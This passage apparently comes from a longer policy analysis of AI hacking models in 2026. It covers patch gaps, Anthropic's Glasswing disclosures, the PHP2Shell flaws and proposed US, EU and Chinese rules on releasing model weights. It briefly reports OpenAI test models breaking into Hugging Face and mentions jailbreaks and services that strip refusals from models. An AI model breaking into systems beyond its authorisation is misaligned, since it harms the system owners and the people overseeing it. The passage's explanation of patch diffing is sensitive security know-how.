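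Refusals can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, according to ThreatDown. Any estimate of the harm from weak safeguards has to subtract benefits like this one.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. This is weak evidence that stronger classifiers work, because the public could use Fable 5 for at most about nine weeks of that period and attackers were mostly using older models. To isolate the effect of safeguards, investigators would need to compare attackers' use of two equally capable models with different protections. Kimi K3.1 Pro could eventually be one of those models, but Moonshot published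 its weights in November, after the attacks described here.

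## The time defenders have before such models spread

Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of leading closed models after four to seven months. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to fix the flaws those models find before anyone can download a similar model. How much they gain depends on whether the finder of a flaw reports it, the software's maintainers release a fix, and everyone who runs the software installs it, because a system stays vulnerable until it has the fix.

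### An invented example

Suppose defenders start using a restricted model on the day its developer announces it. Finding and fixing a flaw takes 3 months, and the share of systems without the fix then halves every 2 months. If a comparable model with weak safeguards arrives after L months, and L is at least 3, the share of systems still exposed is

0.5^((L − 3) / 2)

Finding and fixing the flaw takes 3 months regardless of the lag. Shortening the lag from 6 months to 4 therefore cuts the time users have to install the fix from 3 months to one, and raises the share of systems still exposed from about 35 percent to about 71 percent.

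| Lag | Exposed in the example | Exposed if finding and fixing takes 2 months | Exposed if the unpatched share halves every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 months | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| 7 months | 25% | 18% | 6% |

Releasing the fix a month sooner helps defenders exactly as much as an extra month of lag. Defenders who get access late lose that much time. Glasswing's first partners had almost seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, while organizations that joined in June had about five. In the example, that difference raises the exposed share from 25 to 50 percent.

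The example also assumes that everyone installs the fix eventually. If one system in five never gets it, 48 percent of systems are exposed after 6 months and 24 percent after a year. The share would never fall below 20 percent, however long the lag.

### What the defender programs have found and fixed

In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, so it may understate how long patching takes. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to open-source projects, or 14 percent.

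Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded its totals for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November. These figures cover flaws of every severity.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
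| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 (94%) | 4,458 (88%) |

The share of reported flaws without a known patch has fallen slightly, but the number of such flaws has tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, at least 61 percent of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later. In the invented example, if a fix took five months, 71 percent of systems would be exposed when a rival model arrived after six months.

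These figures probably overstate the danger, because some reports don't describe serious flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Some projects also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches.

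A harsher assessment comes from Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's detailed public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. But the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, and VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The ledger's low number therefore probably reflects slow record keeping more than slow repair. VulnCheck is right that the two sets of figures don't match, which makes Anthropic's results harder to check.

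VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of those 442 vulnerabilities. This is mildly reassuring, but many of the flaws are new, and most of what the models found isn't public yet.

The main bottleneck is human work. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to report more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

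Companies that repair their own code seem to do better than open-source projects. Anthropic says this is partly because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 in a code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month, but Anthropic's update didn't include the share they had fixed. Some vendors have also changed their routines. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web.

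OpenAI's defender programs are harder to assess because the number of people with access doesn't measure how many flaws they have fixed. The company launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed, and in April it planned to give thousands of verified defenders access to its more permissive models.

### A published fix can reveal the flaw

When an open-source project releases a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old. The changed lines show where the mistake was and often what kind it was. If the fix adds a check on the length of a file name, for example, an attacker can guess that an overlong name used to overflow the program's memory. The attacker can then build an exploit and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Attackers can also compare compiled programs, though that takes more work.

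Security researchers call the time between the release of a fix and its installation the patch gap. Capable models make the gap more dangerous because they can cheaply compare the code before and after the fix and write an exploit. One example is the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, which Lambert discussed.

Defenders therefore have to worry about more than the lag in finding flaws. An attacker who waits for a fix needs only a model that can work out the flaw from the fix, even if that model couldn't have found the flaw on its own. If such models can already be downloaded, the danger in the invented example begins in month 3, when the fix comes out and every system is still exposed.

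Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days, or sooner if a patch is ready, for reports it makes from January 1, 2027. The current limit is 90 days. Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. In the invented example, 71 percent of systems would still lack the fix when those details came out. The delay also does little against an attacker who can work out the flaw from the patch.

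The shorter deadline makes sense if other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger on September 8 and 1,670 on November 2, though some of that increase may come from Anthropic updating its records in large batches. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a flaw goes unreported, the more likely someone else is to find it. If other defenders can find these flaws, attackers probably can too, so keeping quiet for 90 days protects users less than it used to.

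But many maintainers will miss a 30-day deadline. Anthropic can grant another 14 days to those making progress, and it promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Without these measures, a faster schedule would mainly make more flaws public before they are fixed.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two critical flaws in the programming language PHP left defenders with almost no preparation time. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and then steal data or install a hidden way back in. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes an estimate that PHP underpins 70 percent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

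People who report a flaw usually agree with the maintainers to keep it secret until a fix is ready. Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes how news of one flaw got out early despite such an agreement. The PHP team announced that it would release emergency fixes at 10 a.m. Eastern time on October 21. The notice helped administrators prepare, but attackers could also see from it how long they had.

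Some administrators looked for a stopgap, such as switching off a feature that tracks the progress of uploads. PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that the only real protection was to update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Limiting access disrupts service, but it can protect a server before a fix exists.

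Amazon found an exploitation attempt from October 17, four days before the fixes came out, in the records of MadPot, its network of decoy servers. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the fixes came out and that demonstration exploits were appearing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly afterward.

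There is less evidence of actual damage than of attempted attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by October 26 attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. OffSeq, a site that summarizes security reports, lists compromises of real systems, including some devices made by Palo Alto Networks, and says millions of servers remain vulnerable. Those claims are plausible, but a secondhand summary is weak evidence for the figure of millions.

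*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes organizations around the world rushing to patch. Owners of old websites had the hardest time. Digital Matters singles out sites on PHP 8.1 and earlier, and Arghire found that many servers run outdated versions. OffSeq lists emergency fixes for versions back to 7.4, but the flaws were rumored to go back as far as PHP 5. Moving an old site to a newer version can break it, so some owners will put it off even if they know the danger.

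The repairs continued after October 21. Two days later, PHP warned of another way to run code on a server, The Hacker News reported in *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026). The flaw affected only unusual configurations, so PHP advised users to switch off upload tracking and left the fix for its next routine release.

PHP2Shell is good evidence that AI-assisted audits can find critical flaws in software that most of the web depends on. The emergency response probably prevented many break-ins, though nobody knows how many. But the audits led to the reports that leaked, and attackers may have learned of the flaws only because of the leak. It isn't clear whether the attacker behind the October 17 attempt used leaked information or found a flaw independently.

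The case shows much less about rivals with weak safeguards, because none of these accounts links the attackers to a particular model, and the first attempt came six days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if a model that could find the flaws had already been free to download, the researchers might not have found them first.

### Who should get access first

The case for giving large software makers access first is that their fixes protect everyone who installs them. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, that includes small hospitals and businesses that never had access to Mythos Preview. A few dozen well-chosen companies can protect billions of people this way, and a small group is also easier to vet and monitor than a large one.

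Schneier on Security points out that this approach gives less attention to industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems. Language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects, and Glasswing's first partners mostly make software of this kind. Mythos might find fewer flaws in the other systems by itself, but an attacker who knows the field could guide it. The essay therefore calls for giving academics and specialists in these areas access. The objection is strong because securing browsers does not fix flaws in medical devices.

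Anthropic has given more defenders access to its models. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the roughly 150 organizations added to Glasswing come from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals in three tiers, with fewer blocks on their work. But most countries still depend on decisions made in the United States. The June export-control order interrupted access even for existing partners, so foreign governments can't safely rely on a head start that Washington can end suddenly.

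Open-source maintainers often have more trouble finding time than getting access to strong models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers them free scans by its strongest models, without waiting for human review. Someone still has to check the results. VulnCheck reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine still to assess.

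The service also favors projects already in good shape. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that the service is for established, critical projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This sensibly limits the work Anthropic creates for volunteers, but projects with the fewest volunteers benefit least from the service.

Small organizations have a similar problem. A clinic with no security team can't do much with a model that finds flaws in its software, because it usually can't change the software. It needs the vendor to fix the product and someone to install the update. Open release would do little for the clinic while helping attackers. The objection to restricted access is therefore a better argument for vetting more kinds of defenders for access, and for paying people to make repairs, than for releasing the model to everyone.

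Anthropic's Cyber Mission, announced in October, is closer to what these defenders need. It provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. But *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

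### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Anthropic expects models like Mythos to eventually make software much more secure. The main reason is that a developer can scan its code before releasing it, while an attacker usually has to wait for the release. The developer also has the source code and has to fix each flaw only once. If both sides use equally good models, the attacker may find little that the developer has missed. Lambert thinks open models can provide balance between attackers and defenders. If so, their spread would help defenders who can't get into a restricted program.

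The argument is plausible for browsers, operating systems and cloud services, where a well-staffed company writes the code and can update most users automatically. Models have become good at the first step, finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that models' success rate on CyberGym, a test of this skill, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

It's too early to tell whether developers are running out of flaws to fix. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This shows how much the earlier model had missed, and the next model may find more. Flaws would more clearly be running out if a stronger model found very little in code that developers had already scanned and repaired. Developers also keep adding flaws as they write new code.

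The argument fails for systems that nobody repairs. A manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting the product. A factory may put off an update because installing it would stop production, and the owner of an old website may not know what version of PHP it runs. Better models will keep finding flaws in these systems, and attackers can use each flaw as long as the system stays in service.

Owners of such systems need protection that works without a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, all of which can limit an attack that uses an unknown flaw. Some owners can also take old equipment off the internet, which blocks most remote attackers however good their models are.

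## Rules and agreements that would bind every developer

Attackers can use any capable model they can reach, so a rule that improves only the best-protected models may do little to reduce hacking. A measure's effect depends mostly on whether it changes the decisions of the developer most willing to release a capable model with weak safeguards. In 2026 that was probably a developer that publishes its models' weights, such as Z.ai, and it was often outside the country making the rule.

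### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

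These rules require developers to publish, report and submit to audits, but not to get approval before a release. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's analysis, points out that SB 53 doesn't prohibit releasing a model with catastrophic risks. The developer only has to review its risk assessment and protections when deciding whether to release it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation under SB 53, and the same for a first violation under New York's law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest that New York's law covers, takes in that much in less than a day.

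The laws make it harder for a company to break its promises quietly. California can fine a company for violating its own published framework. But the company writes the framework, so it can promise little, or add a clause that loosens its obligations when a rival releases a model first.

SB 53 counts making a model available for others to copy and modify as deploying it, so a developer that publishes a model's weights still has these duties. Some of them achieve less once the weights are public, because a developer can't report an incident it never hears about. The duty to publish information about risk assessments is more useful. CAISI found no results from Z.ai on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, and a law like California's would at least push the company to say how it had assessed those risks.

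Z.ai is probably too small to be bound by the main duties in California's and New York's laws, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It earned $105 million in 2025 and will pass the threshold in 2028 if its revenue keeps doubling every year. The services that sell models with their refusals removed are presumably much smaller. Even if Z.ai passed the threshold, a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing that had no office or assets in the United States.

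### The European Union's power over releases

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. These developers must assess and reduce the risks even if they publish the weights, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover such models.

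A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. As CMS explains, signatories such as Anthropic must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes that judgment first, using its own criteria.

Unlike the American state laws, the Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, 15 million euros would be about a sixth of its 2025 revenue. A fine that size might change the company's choice if it wanted European customers.

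To prevent misuse of an open-weight model, however, the Commission would have to act before publication, because a recall can't reach downloaded copies.

A developer could also keep its model out of Europe. CMS says it is unclear whether the Act covers a model if the developer blocks it in the EU but someone elsewhere uses it to hack EU systems. The Act does apply when people use a system's output in the EU, but an attacker's exploit fits that provision awkwardly. Blocking European downloads of an open-weight model would do little to keep it out, because anyone elsewhere could pass on a copy.

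### What the June order against Anthropic achieved

On June 2, 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on frontier models and hacking. According to the Stimson Center, the order created a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the order should go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks including hacking and biological weapons.

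Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power on Anthropic alone when it ordered that foreign nationals be barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

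The department withdrew the order on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export either model. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* links the decision to safeguards that Anthropic had added by then. So a government that could interrupt sales got a closed developer to strengthen its protections in under three weeks.

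However, the order gave developers almost the opposite of the right incentives. It stopped one of the best-protected models on the market, while Z.ai needed no American license to publish GLM-5.2 days later. The order also applied based on users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check nationality, but such checks would not stop American criminals.

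Sobhan reported that the US government had also asked a second company, OpenAI, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But OpenAI, too, ran a closed model and already checked the identities of many users doing security work.

An order without a published standard can also discourage developers from being open about flaws. If one jailbreak can get a product shut down worldwide, they have a reason to avoid testers who might find one. The Stimson Center notes that the order followed a public dispute over military use of Claude, which raised suspicions that the government was disciplining a company it disliked. A written test that applied to every developer would reduce both problems.

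### China's draft would make open release easier

On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

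This would encourage a company releasing a model abroad to publish the weights. Running a restricted model on overseas servers could require an ordinary license, while an open-source release would need only the simplified one, after which the technology would count as public. A government trying to prevent hacking would prefer that the company run the model on its own overseas servers, where the company could still monitor it.

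The simplified license could still be useful. If officials had to see a model before its developer published the weights, they could require tests of its hacking ability, or a delay. The ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but also said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft didn't prevent Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the ministry released it.

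### Amodei's plan to test models and block some of them

Amodei's proposal is the most direct American attempt to take the decision away from the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his first essay on the subject, was published in September. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

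The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation built on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes them in some detail:

1. Developers assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for dangers including hacking. The government can block a release or a training run.
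3. Outside evaluators get access like an employee's, in the way that bank supervisors keep examiners on site.
4. Developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards and security.

The second and fifth principles apply most directly to rivals with weak safeguards. If an agency blocks the release of any model that can write working exploits until its safeguards pass a test, a developer can't get to market sooner by omitting those safeguards. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power used for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its model safer.

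OpenAI's proposals leave more to the developer than Anthropic's do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a plan OpenAI published that spring with one Anthropic published eight days later. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan, modeled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse one. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits again on November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, but Parekh notes that they specified no government role or enforcement.

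Any such test would have to treat open-weight models separately, because a good result on the developer's own service is almost no evidence that a downloaded copy is safe. The agency would need to test the bare weights and then try retraining them. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview might never pass. A standard that treated every developer equally could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, with all the harm to defenders, researchers and poorer countries that supporters of open weights describe.

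A developer can use a safety case to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in which the developer states its claim, evidence, assumptions and unknowns. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends safety cases and independent checks before release. Safety cases could cover both open-weight and closed releases, but they can't cover capabilities that spread without any developer's decision, such as through published research or unauthorized distillation.

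The fourth principle is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check it, but it could also shorten American developers' lead over open-weight developers abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, and Parekh says Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. If American leaders reached each new level two or three months later and open-weight developers abroad didn't slow down, their lag of four to seven months could shrink to between one and five. Defenders would then have less time with each new capability before attackers got it, although attackers wouldn't get it any sooner than they otherwise would. The real effect would probably be smaller, because followers learn partly from the leaders' models.

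### Is it regulatory capture?

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped its own rules to suit itself, often by keeping out competitors. The charge is plausible because audits and resident evaluators take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's, and a standard that open-weight models can't pass would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals.

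Other parts of the plan fit the charge of self-interest less well. A company trying to protect itself would usually want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from liability. Mowshowitz, the blogger known as Zvi, agrees with both points, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives don't line up. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training.

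Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of the suspicion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but considers him a poor choice to set the pace because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is an argument for an independent regulator, whereas Sacks has favored letting companies regulate themselves. An agency could partly answer both objections by writing its own thresholds, publishing its tests, and paying for small developers to take them.

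The plan's prospects are uncertain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, while *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Both can be true, since it is easier to agree on limits in general than on an agency that can stop a training run. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any bill still needs Trump's signature, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

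### Agreements between companies

The administration's alternative is a voluntary agreement. On September 29, the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) joined Trump in signing one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

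The accord covers some developers whose safeguards need improvement, and an outside auditor might press xAI and Google to fix jailbreaks like those Far.ai found. But the accord sets no minimum level of protection, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot signed it.

A stronger agreement might conflict with competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn deals between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harms.

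If AI companies agree to delay their models, a court could see a restriction on output. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Version | How it works | Risk under US competition law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause when a member's model fails | Considerable, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
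| Mutual auditor | Each company promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Pausing requirement | A law tells companies to pause | None from obeying the law |

By the same reasoning, an agreement on minimum safeguards is probably easier to defend than one on delays. Companies that adopt a common test for their hacking classifiers can still sell as much as they like. A promise never to publish the weights of a model above some level of ability looks more like a restriction on output. Felstead thinks courts might well uphold most safety collaboration, such as companies testing each other's models, but that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from collaborating.

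Congress could remove some of the doubt. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many joint research projects, and companies that notify the government can limit the damages they might owe. But the law excludes agreements to restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that have a clear safety trigger, a time limit and a review process. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyber threats.

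Regulators could act faster. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, could issue new ones that protect safety work. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a specific plan. Neither step gives full protection, because private businesses and state attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases. For the same reason, Trump's signature on the accord doesn't guarantee that the standards its members write together are lawful.

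An exemption would make agreements safer for the companies that want them, but it would not force any company to join. An agreement could make things worse if a company outside it gained the customers who disliked the members' refusals.

### Rules that stop at a border

National rules don't bind foreign competitors, so they have the same weakness as a penalty on only one of two rival developers. If the United States barred its companies from publishing capable models, users could download Chinese ones instead. The Stimson Center warns that customers of closed models may also switch if they fear losing access to American AI.

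Still, a rule that binds only the leading developers can be worth having. Open-weight models lag by several months partly because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their weights. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra tomorrow, defenders would lose all the preparation time the lag now gives them. An American law could prevent such a release even if it had no effect on Z.ai.

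Amodei's response to Chinese competition includes support for three bills that would tighten controls on chip technology. Having fewer chips would make it harder for a Chinese developer to train a strong model, which might lengthen the lag. But chip controls give that developer no reason to add safeguards, and they could make open release more attractive to a company that can't serve all its customers itself.

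American policy would probably need China's cooperation to change what Z.ai or Moonshot publishes. In a July 28 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about AI that builds AI, not published models that help criminals, but an agreement on either problem would depend on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

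Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the most ambitious agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Because the two governments don't trust each other, verification is central to the proposal. Such an agreement would be very hard to negotiate, and it goes much further than is needed to prevent misuse of hacking models.

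A narrower agreement could cover only the models that developers release. Each of the two governments could require developers to run an exploit test on a model before publishing its weights, and to delay publication if the model scored above an agreed level. Compliance would be fairly easy to check afterwards, because either government could download the model and run the test itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. In race models, restraint lasts longer when rivals notice a violation quickly, and they would be unlikely to miss the release of a leading model. Amodei's resident evaluators would help with unreleased models, which are much harder to check.

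Some small signs suggest that such an agreement is possible. Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it, China's draft mentions misuse, and Amodei, in his second essay, welcomes a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. None of these commits either government to delaying a release.

A single violation of a reciprocal promise could do permanent damage. If China published a dangerous model and the United States responded by ending its own restrictions, attackers would only gain a second dangerous model. A better response would hurt the violator without releasing another model, for example by limiting its access to chips or customers. Other countries with capable developers would also have to join the agreement, or companies could release dangerous models from those countries.

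An agreement would not affect models that people can already download, including K3.1 Pro. It would have to be in place before the next large jump in hacking ability reaches open-weight models. Current lags suggest this could happen between late February and late May 2027. New York's reporting rules will apply by then, but Illinois's first audits won't begin until 2028.
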